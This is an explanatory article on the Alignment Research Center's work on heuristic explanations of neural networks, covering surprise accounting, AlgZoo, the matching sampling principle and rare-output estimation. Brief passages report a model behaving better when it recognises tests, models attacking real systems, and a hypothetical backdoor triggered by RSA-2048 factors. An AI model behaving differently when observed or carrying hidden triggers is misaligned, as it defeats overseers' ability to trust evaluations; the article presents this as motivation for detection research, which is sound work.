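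The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since focused more on its goal of matching random sampling than on a complete set of rules. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, ARC preferred the term "mechanistic estimate", and it had not yet found one that met this goal for a network with 432 weights.

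## Measuring a heuristic explanation in bits

A heuristic estimate can be close to the truth by luck, and somebody who already knows a network's accuracy can invent a calculation that arrives at it. A small error therefore doesn't show that an estimate explains much. In 2024 ARC proposed a measure called surprise accounting. It asks how surprising a network's behaviour still is once we have the explanation, and adds anything surprising about the explanation itself:

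total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit and ten heads in a row have ten. The surprise of the explanation is the total, in bits, of the things in it that worked out for no apparent reason. We can also think of these things as free parameters, settings we chose to fit the network.

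The two terms correspond to the length of a compact proof and the tightness of its bound. Proof length and tightness don't share a unit, but these two terms are both measured in bits, so we can add them, and the explanation with the lowest total is the best. The total also helps us identify empty explanations. If we just assert the answers to 256 yes-or-no questions, nothing remains to be explained, but the assertion itself takes 256 bits.

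### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of logic gates that has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The top half of the circuit combines the eight inputs in pairs, then the four results in pairs, then the last two, using seven AND or OR gates. The bottom half does the same to the same eight inputs with seven other gates, and a final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Some of the connections also have NOT gates, apparently placed at random. Yet the circuit outputs TRUE whichever inputs we try.

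With no explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could give either output. If we treat the outputs as coin flips, the chance that all of them are TRUE is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so the surprise is 256 bits. A brute-force proof would check the same number of cases.

We might then notice that the final gate is an OR. It could equally well have been an AND, so this takes one bit to specify. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits. The total falls to 107.25 bits.

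The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. Where the eight inputs enter, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate, so the two halves start from opposite values. In every later pair, either both connections have a NOT gate or neither does. There are 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 pairs, including the pair that enters the final gate. Each had an even chance of fitting the pattern, so noticing it takes 15 bits.

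In return, we learn that the two halves tend to disagree. If one gate in a pair of corresponding gates is an AND and the other is an OR, opposite inputs give opposite outputs. If both gates are the same kind, the outputs are unrelated on average. We haven't yet looked at which gates are which, so we presume that half of the pairs match. The correlation between the halves therefore shrinks from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125. The final OR gate outputs FALSE only if both halves do, and the negative correlation lowers the chance of that from 25% to about 21.9%. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 91.17 bits, for a total of 107.17 bits.

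Finally, we notice that each AND gate in the top half is paired with an OR gate in the bottom half, and each OR gate with an AND gate. Specifying this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair. Opposite values now stay opposite through every pair of gates, because "not (A and B)" equals "(not A) or (not B)". The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE, and the output is always TRUE as well.

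| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE on an input | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the NOT gates | 16 | 78.1% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the AND and OR gates | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof, since it rules out FALSE for every input. The two before it only make TRUE more likely.

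The pattern of NOT gates is barely worth noticing by itself, because describing it takes 15 bits and saves about 15.1. The pattern of AND and OR gates would save nothing without it, but together they explain everything. ARC hopes to find explanations automatically by gradient descent, which adjusts free parameters in small steps to lower the total surprise. This could be a problem, because a search that keeps only the steps with an immediate benefit could easily miss a pair of patterns like this.

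### When there is nothing better to find

We usually can't tell whether a better explanation exists, but here ARC built the circuit. It chose the top half at random, made a negated copy for the bottom half and joined them with an OR gate. A random circuit of this shape would meet the explanation's 23 conditions about once in 2²³ tries, or once in 8.4 million. ARC calls selecting for such a circuit "optimization". If an explanation's total surprise equals the number of bits of optimization behind the behaviour, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

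The outputs of a cryptographic hash function are designed to look random. If a circuit computed one bit of such a function, and that bit was TRUE for 131 of the 256 inputs, the best explanation would be that the outputs behave like coin flips. This explanation isn't a proof, but ARC doesn't expect any explanation of a hash function to improve on it. We would probably have to run the circuit on all 256 inputs to prove that the count is 131.

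Suppose somebody generated random hash circuits until one happened to output TRUE on every input. This would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or 256 bits of optimization, and the resulting circuit would probably have no explanation with a total below 256 bits. ARC's circuit gives the same outputs but has a 23-bit explanation.

We can use the same reasoning to decide whether a lookup table explains how a network recalls memorised facts. Say a network has learned which of 1,000 plants are edible. A table with an entry for every plant takes 1,000 bits. If a 20-bit rule about plant families gives the right answer for all but 30 plants, identifying the exceptions takes about 190 more bits. The total is about 210 bits, so the rule is a far better explanation than the table. But if edibility followed no rule that the network could use, the table would be as good an explanation as any. ARC considers a lookup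 table good enough when no other explanation has a lower total surprise. This standard is more lenient than the view that a list of separate cases never explains anything.

### Description length and free parameters

Surprise accounting closely resembles the minimum description length principle, a method for choosing between statistical models. For each model, we add the number of bits needed to describe it to the number needed to describe the data given the model, and we choose the model with the smallest total. ARC compares surprise accounting to the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter to a penalty for poor fit.

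Surprise accounting keeps the circuit fixed and compares explanations of its behaviour, rather than looking for the model of the data with the shortest description. In the circuit example, the data would be the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE. The model with the shortest description is a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. It summarises the data extremely well, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit also always outputs TRUE.

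Both methods' totals depend on a starting assumption about what is likely, which ARC calls a reference class. Noticing that the final gate is an OR counts as one bit because we assumed that the gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If all 16 possible gates with two inputs and one output were equally likely, the same observation would count as four bits. ARC also treats the tree shape and the wiring as given. If the bottom half could have received the eight inputs in any of the 40,320 possible orders, the fact that its order matches the top half's would count as up to 15 bits.

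For a logic circuit, most people would accept ARC's choices. For a trained network, it is much less clear which features are free parameters and which come with the architecture, or how many bits to count for a weight of 0.98 that an explanation treats as 1. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, has said that ARC wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, and even subjective ones that correspond to no precise probability distribution. He acknowledged that much of the method for counting bits remains ambiguous or informal. A score in bits is therefore less objective than it looks, because two careful people could score the same explanation differently.

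One possible remedy comes from the theory of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is low for a million zeros and very high for a million random digits, even though the only important fact about those digits is that they are random. A related quantity, sophistication, leaves the randomness out. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is a typical member. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (ARC, 2026), a researcher's personal account of the programme, suggests specifying a network's structure in a similar way, by describing a distribution from which the network's unusual weights could be a typical draw.

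The author applies the idea to AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are a very short, complete description of the network. But recovering the network from that description means repeating the whole training run. So a useful explanation might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. The author calls many of these thoughts "half-baked" and says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The author adds that good toy examples would help greatly, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

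### AlgZoo

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases for attempts to understand networks completely. ARC scores explanations of these networks in two ways. The first is surprise accounting, which defines full understanding as a total surprise no greater than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network. The second measures the error of the explanation's estimate for a given amount of computation, compared with random sampling. ARC considers doing well on the second measure easier than full understanding and more relevant to practical uses.

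The networks that ARC has studied longest are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The numbers come from a standard normal distribution. The networks read them one at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each.

| Hidden neurons | Length of list | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | Full |
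| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

In a list of two, the second-largest number is just the smaller one. ARC built a perfect network for this by hand, using only weights of 1 and −1. If the numbers are x and y, its two hidden neurons, u and v, first become

u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, −x)

Whether x is positive or negative, u − v = x. After reading y, the neurons become

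u′ = max(0, y − u + v) = max(0, y − x) and v′ = max(0, u − v − y) = max(0, x − y)

The logit for the first position is u′ − v′, which equals y − x, and the logit for the second position is x − y. The smaller number therefore always gets the larger logit.

The trained network works in a similar way, but its weights only roughly balance. Suppose x is positive and two weights multiply u by −0.8 and 1.2 instead of the correct −1 and 1. For the list (10, 9), u′ is 9 − 8 = 1 and v′ is 12 − 9 = 3, while the correct network would have 0 and 1. The gap between the two logits doubles, but the second logit is still larger, so the answer is still right.

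To estimate the trained network's accuracy, ARC divided the possible pairs (x, y) into six regions. In each region, the difference between the two logits has the form ax − by, where a and b are positive constants. In four of the regions, knowing which constant is larger is enough. The other two contain the line where x equals y, and the network is perfect there only if a and b are equal. The constants differ by about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹), so the network gives wrong answers in two slivers, which take up one part in 2π × 2¹¹ of all directions from the origin. The estimated error rate is therefore about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists to get this close.

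The surprise of this explanation comes from three sets of checks:

- The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
- Which constant is larger in each of four regions costs 4 bits.
- The near-equality of a and b in the remaining two regions costs 11 bits each, or 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left over because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization in training, since training probably had to make those constants nearly equal, but it hasn't measured that amount separately. One of the 14 bits arguably isn't a coincidence, because swapping the two hidden neurons along with their weights gives an equivalent network with different signs.

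ARC checked the regions one by one, which wouldn't work for a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store all the weights. Training can't put in more optimization than that, so the explanation could no longer count as full understanding.

The network with 32 weights is already deep enough for this to matter. ARC used approximate symmetries to handle several regions together, and produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which need different amounts of computation and roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less certain of this than it is for the smallest one. The analysis also helped ARC build an improved version by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

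### Where the analysis stopped

For the network with 432 weights, ARC looked for neurons with recognisable jobs, as interpretability researchers usually do. Two of the 16 neurons together keep track of the largest number so far. One holds the maximum before the latest number, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. For the list 3, 5, 4, 7, their values are approximately:

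| Latest number | Previous maximum | Excess over it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 |

Three more neurons build on these two. One computes how far the latest number falls below the maximum. The other two do the same with a maximum that leaves out one of the recent numbers. These maxima help with the task because leaving out the largest number makes the maximum the second-largest. ARC extended the idea to all ten positions and hand-built a network with 22 hidden neurons that is 99% accurate.

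That still doesn't explain the trained network. Most of its other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade version. Even the five recognisable neurons follow their formulas only approximately, and the errors grow as the formulas get more complicated. ARC therefore couldn't use what it knew to produce an adequate estimate of the 95.3% accuracy. It invites others to find a method that matches sampling on this network, and would consider success on this or most of the other larger networks in the collection a major breakthrough.

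The method looks good on a model with 32 weights but fails on one with 432, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to understand a model with billions. The comparison is a little unfair, because language models may organise their computation more neatly than a tiny network that has to reuse every neuron. But language models can also find the second-largest of ten numbers, so fully understanding one would include explaining how it does this.

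### Whether full understanding is worth seeking

*AlgZoo* appeared while interpretability researchers were disputing whether to aim for full understanding. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had turned from complete reverse engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes near-complete reverse engineering as still "far out of reach" and argues that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding.

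The main example is a safety test of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, which raised the rate to about 8%. They didn't need to know how the rest of the model worked to do this.

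The DeepMind team had also spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal values into features, only a few of which are active at once. The team reduced the reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but couldn't tell how much a smaller error mattered. Nanda and colleagues now recommend choosing in advance a concrete task on which success would indicate real progress. Surprise accounting might also address their problem, since it would measure the features and the remaining error on the same scale. But it wouldn't show whether a better score helps with any safety task, which is what the team most wanted to know.

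Nanda and colleagues don't dismiss ambitious work or rule out that it could eventually succeed. One reader replied that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to plan this way, and asked what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had considered only ideas likely to produce results within ten years.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. For years it mainly aimed to fully understand how models work by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now focuses more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This is partly because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. The team also has to investigate incidents, such as models attacking real computer systems,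 and find out what the model was "thinking" at the time.

Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, has argued that full understanding may be closer than either team supposes. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because a famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) disputes this conclusion. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

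Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of a neuron as two separate sides, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. Many apparent mixtures of jobs are natural extensions of one job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

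The essay had a mixed reception. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and that Hilton replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

A later companion paper from Goodfire found that a model's loss rose by only 2.9% when it kept just the most active 7.8% of the neurons in its selected expert blocks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore leave far more to explain, even though they need a smaller share of their neurons.

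Single neurons are already useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons usually detect harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. These results support the pragmatic case as much as the ambitious one, because neither use requires a complete explanation.

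Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are less contradictory than they look, because a neuron can have a clear label even if nobody can calculate what it contributes to the model's performance. In the network with 432 weights, ARC has approximate formulas for five of the 16 neurons. These formulas are more precise than verbal labels, but ARC still can't produce a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy. If Cammarata is right, researchers will find structure in models more easily. To explain a model in ARC's sense, they would still have to combine the labels into an estimate of its loss and account for the interactions and small errors that the labels leave out.

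## Estimates that must do as well as random sampling

Since 2025, ARC has judged explanations mainly by whether they let us estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Before that, ARC had no benchmark for deciding when a heuristic estimate was good enough. Researchers can test by experiment whether a method meets the new standard, and in some cases they can prove that it does.

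Random sampling is hard to beat because its accuracy doesn't depend on how complicated the network is, but ARC conjectures that reasoning from the weights can always do at least as well.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. Its first version has four ingredients:

- M is an architecture, and θ is the list of weights that makes it a particular network. The network takes a random input x and returns a number, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
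- π is an explanation of the network, which can't be longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ.
- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε requires a more accurate estimate but allows more time.
- G is the estimator, a program that takes θ, π and ε and returns an estimate of the network's average output.

According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has a short explanation π, such that G meets three conditions at every tolerance:

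1. It takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)]
3. It is mechanistic, which roughly means that it reasons from the network's structure and doesn't generalise from sampled outputs.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. With ε = 0.01, a sampler runs the network on 10,000 inputs, and the expected squared error of its estimate is the variance of the output divided by 10,000.

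Only G has to use the explanation, so ARC expects that it could be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to follow. ARC thinks an explanation of this length is enough because it would be an "outrageous coincidence" for an object to contain much more structure than its size allows.

As ARC points out, this version of the principle is easy to cheat. Somebody could write the network's average output in π, and G could copy it. The verifier for a compact proof prevents this by checking the interpretation against the weights, but the three conditions don't require G to check anything.

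ARC's solution is to split the input into a context, c, and a remainder, x. G has to estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and π must be the same for every c. The second condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M(c, x)]]

For example, c could be the first half of a prompt and x the second half. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, each with its own average, so π can't list all the averages. It has to describe something about the network that helps estimate the average for most contexts.

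The condition limits only the average error over contexts. ARC couldn't require accuracy on every context, because c might be the code of a program that the network then runs. Since π doesn't depend on c, G would have to analyse even the most difficult program without help specific to that program.

Even in the final version, G doesn't have to verify π. ARC gives the example of a training procedure that tries many random networks and keeps one with an unusually high average output. There is no structural reason for the high average, so π can only describe how the procedure chose the network, and G has to accept that description without checking it. If G had to verify π, ARC would want to multiply G's time limit by the number of weights, which it doesn't expect to be feasible in practice. So the principle implies that a good explanation exists, but not that G would detect a bad one. A false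 π could make an estimate too high or too low, whereas a false interpretation can't raise a compact proof's bound above the true accuracy.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

Without the third condition, the principle would be trivial, because sampling already meets the other two on average. The conjecture's content therefore depends on the meaning of "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined.

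ARC gives the example of a network with about a million (2²⁰) possible inputs. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for the network's average output, and π contains nothing else of use. G then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. It adds up the 100 outputs it has computed and still estimates 0 for the others, because it has no argument connecting them to those 100.

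This answer is badly wrong if the network always returns 1. But ARC believes that there would then be a short explanation of why it does, and G should return 1 once it has that explanation.

In 2025 ARC suggested, as a rough rule, that a method is mechanistic if it avoids random sampling. A more precise 2026 account by an ARC researcher allows an estimator to choose at random which cases to check, as long as the estimate doesn't rely on the unchecked cases resembling the checked ones. This also applies to parts of a network, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't treat them as correlated in general on that basis.

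ARC insists on this because a model might behave well whenever it is likely to be under test. No number of good outputs can rule that out, but examining the mechanism that produces them might. ARC also expects that using a model's structure will save a great deal of computation. In its example, a detector fires only when three independent one-in-a-million conditions all hold. Knowing that the conditions are independent reduces the number of samples needed from about 10¹⁸ to about three million.

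ARC would use estimates like this in training. One algorithm would search for the kinds of input on which the detector fires most often, while another adjusted the model to make it fire less. Plain sampling would almost always give both algorithms an estimated rate of zero, which would not guide the search or the adjustments. The three separate probabilities in the example still come from sampling, so estimating them from the weights could reduce the number of samples needed even further.

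The principle requires G only to match sampling because some of what a network does may have no pattern. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first ten affect the output, and the outputs for their 1,024 combinations are effectively random, with 49% of them 1. The explanation identifies the ten bits that matter, and G checks their combinations. With enough time to check all 1,024, G gets the exact answer, while a sampler would need about 10,000 runs to tell 49% from 50%. With time for only 512 checks, G has to assume that half of the remaining outputs are 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC expects much larger gains over sampling for trained networks because they have more structure.

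### Rare outputs in small language models

A better method than sampling would be most useful for rare outputs. In 2024, before ARC had formulated the principle, Wu and Hilton compared several methods of estimating how often a given token would be a language model's top prediction. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as hexadecimal characters or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters.

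For each model and kind of input, the team ran the model on about four billion (2³²) random inputs to measure each output token's true probability, then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once.

There were two types of method. The first, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is more common, and then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes a particular input 1,000 times more likely, each occurrence of that input is given a weight of 1/1,000. Both versions of importance sampling used the model's gradients to decide which tokens to favour, so they were not strictly black-box, but they still had to find actual inputs that produced the rare output.

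Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of a rare token without finding an input that produces it. The main version records the model's final internal vector on many random inputs and splits each vector into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, on the assumption that the parts are independent. From 65,536 vectors, this gives more than four billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the rare token.

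Importance sampling and extrapolation both beat plain sampling, but importance sampling tended to be more accurate. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling can work only if someone can find a bad input. ARC gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number nobody has factorised. A search would never find this trigger, but someone might be able to tell from the weights that the model has one.

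The ranking also depends on how we score the estimates. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so the team first adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities.

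Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They propose a family of scores that stay finite when the estimate is zero and let the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also introduce a method that reaches a rare event in stages, so a one-in-a-million event might be six one-in-ten steps in a row. It searches among the model's internal vectors, because searches among actual inputs often found nothing for the rarest tokens and returned zero.

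When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it on the other model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method could do better than the new method because it tends to overestimate. This bias is useful in a safety audit but would cause false alarms elsewhere.

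None of these methods is fully mechanistic by ARC's later standard. Even extrapolation gets the shape of the distribution from sampled inputs, though it then uses the presumption of independence to make estimates well beyond what the samples contain.

### Random problems

ARC first tried to match sampling on problems with no learned parameters. One, about half-spaces, is to estimate the fraction of all directions that are within 90° of each of k random vectors. This fraction is also the probability that k ReLU units with random weights are all active at once.

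With two vectors 60° apart in a plane, the answer is a third. Each vector alone rules out half of the directions, so presuming independence gives a quarter. This estimate is too low because directions close to one vector are often close to the other, so the two vectors rule out many of the same directions. With many vectors in many dimensions, there are too many of these overlaps to handle exactly.

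ARC's estimator takes the vectors one at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates which directions satisfy the conditions so far, multiplies it by the next condition, and simplifies the result to a low-degree polynomial. The time limit determines the degree. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) generalises this approach by alternating an exact step with a simplification that keeps the information most likely to matter for the remaining factors.

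The general method also applies to random logic formulas. A clause such as "A or B or not C" is false for one in eight assignments of TRUE and FALSE to its variables. For a formula with ten clauses, the presumption of independence gives (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%, as the fraction of assignments that satisfy them all. Clauses that share variables make the true fraction higher or lower, and the estimator has to account for this. ARC reports matching sampling on this problem, on half-spaces, and on the permanent of a random matrix, which is a sum over every way to choose one entry from each row and column.

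### Wide networks with random weights

The main result so far is for MLPs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* studies networks with n inputs, n outputs, L hidden layers of n units each, and no biases. The weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, a standard way to initialise a ReLU network before training. The inputs are also normally distributed. The estimator receives the weights of one network and estimates its average output without running it on any input.

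The method is cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022, but the older version isn't accurate enough. In a wide random network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 when n is 256. An activation function's effect on a covariance is a series in powers of that covariance (1/16, 1/256, 1/4,096 and so on), so we can drop most of the terms. But a neuron's variance is about 1, so its powers don't shrink. The new version therefore separately handles terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. Without this and one other correction, the error doesn't fall as the network gets wider.

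The paper proves two theorems about the average squared error over random weights, for a fixed number of layers and activation functions that are polynomials. The basic algorithm matches sampling, up to a constant factor. A faster version reaches a squared error of order ε² in time

O(n/ε²), compared with O(n²/ε²) for sampling

as long as ε² is no larger than about 1/n². The faster version therefore beats sampling by a factor of about n once the network is wide enough. How wide it has to be depends on the constants, which get worse with depth.

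The experiments used ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, though the team believes that the proofs would extend to it. To find the true averages, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. At a width of 256, the results were:

| Hidden layers | Advantage over sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 times |
| 4 | about 10 to 100 times |
| 8 | none for the most detailed version tested |

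An advantage of 100 means sampling would need 100 times as many operations to achieve the same squared error. Quasi-Monte Carlo, a standard improvement on sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly, had an advantage of only 1 to 10.

The advantage over sampling shrinks with depth. Tracking cumulants of one order higher takes roughly n times as many operations, but the team conjectures that it reduces the squared error by a factor of only n/L, while sampling with n times as many operations reduces it by a factor of n. If so, the advantage can shrink by a factor of about eight with every extra order in a network with eight hidden layers. The team doesn't know how to match sampling when the depth grows without limit, or when the width is fixed and the estimate must become ever more accurate. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, offered at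 least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, starting with networks of width 256 and eight hidden layers.

The table counts arithmetic operations, not running time. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

The method did especially well on rare events. In one test, the team estimated how often a neuron's input would exceed 3 in a network with four hidden layers, using about as many operations as 5,695 random samples would take. That many samples are nearly useless for estimating probabilities much below 1 in 5,695, but the method's typical error was still under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000.

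The team also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, without running either on sampled inputs. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the small network stops being random as soon as training begins, so the theorems no longer apply.

### A stronger conjecture that turned out to be false

ARC hoped to replace the undefined word "mechanistic" with a formal condition. If some mechanistic estimator always beat sampling, even slightly, researchers could ask AI systems to search for any estimator that did so, without having to explain what "mechanistic" means.

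The proposed condition was that an estimator's cumulative squared error, the sum of its squared errors as its budget grows, must be finite. Sampling fails this condition because its squared error with m samples is proportional to 1/m, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. To meet it, an estimator has to improve on sampling by roughly a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) found estimators that do this for several problems, including random logic formulas, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*.

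In December 2026, ARC reported that the general conjecture fails. ARC had worked on the topic for about six months and was about to release its paper when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The team verified the counterexample in Lean. It refutes only the version that counts how many times an estimator looks at its input. The version about running time is very likely false too, but disproving it may require an unproved assumption from complexity theory.

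The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires mechanistic estimates only to do as well as sampling. The team considers it slight evidence against the principle and stronger evidence against the hope of a simple formal substitute. That hope already had a weakness, because quasi-Monte Carlo often beats sampling in the required way but isn't mechanistic. The counterexample does count against a bolder claim in *returning to arc*, that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem, at least if "faster" means faster by a logarithmic factor.

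Nobody can yet strictly prove or refute the principle, because the word "mechanistic" in it is undefined. ARC can still establish particular cases because its researchers agree in practice on which methods count as mechanistic. They now consider the person-year they spent on the stronger conjecture a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon be able to solve formal problems like it.

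### The first trained layer

Most of the problems on which ARC has matched sampling have random parameters. (In one exception, reported alongside the counterexample, Hilton and colleagues can estimate the covariance of the output of a chain of linear operations even in the worst case.) A random network has no structure for an explanation to describe, so π can be empty. The results on random networks therefore test the estimator but not the principle's more distinctive claim, that a short explanation can make up for whatever training has put into the weights. ARC compares its progress to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be to update the explanation after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

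The most direct attempt concerns MLPs with a very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights, and trained second-layer weights. Ordinary cumulant propagation may fail on these networks. It keeps the low-order cumulants because they are the largest in a random network, but training could produce second-layer weights that make a high-order cumulant more important.

ARC instead approximates the network, up to its final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs, and uses the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. If the hidden layer is wide enough, π has room for all the coefficients that matter, and ARC believes π could learn them during training. To compute the average output from the coefficients, the estimator has to sum an infinite series. It can approximate the sum by brute force when the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input. For more moderate sizes, ARC reported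 substantial but incomplete progress in November 2025.

Even a full solution would cover only networks with a single trained layer. ARC has still not matched random sampling on the 432-weight network in *AlgZoo*, a network in which every weight is trained.

### Finding the explanation during training

A good explanation is not much use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, which it calls "train and explain". For every training algorithm T that turns a random seed s into weights, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation and takes at most a constant multiple as long as T. G's squared error, averaged over both seeds and contexts, then has to match that of sampling.

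Because E has the seed, it can follow the whole training run and add to the explanation as structure appears in the weights. If this took as long as training, it would double the cost of producing a model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

Cryptography suggests why a network's finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than running it would. Studying the weights of a network scrambled this way would not help, but someone who had watched the scrambling would still know the original network.

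The leading idea at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is to explain a network with a compressed description of its weights. ARC notes that this could fail if the network begins by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) to its own weights. The structure that matters could then be in the function's output, and a short description of the weights might not reveal it.

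### The no-coincidence principle

ARC is optimistic about explanations because of the no-coincidence principle, a name it takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. According to this principle, if something happens that is extremely unlikely by a reasonable heuristic estimate, there is a structural reason for it. ARC adds that the reason should not take much longer to state than the surprising fact.

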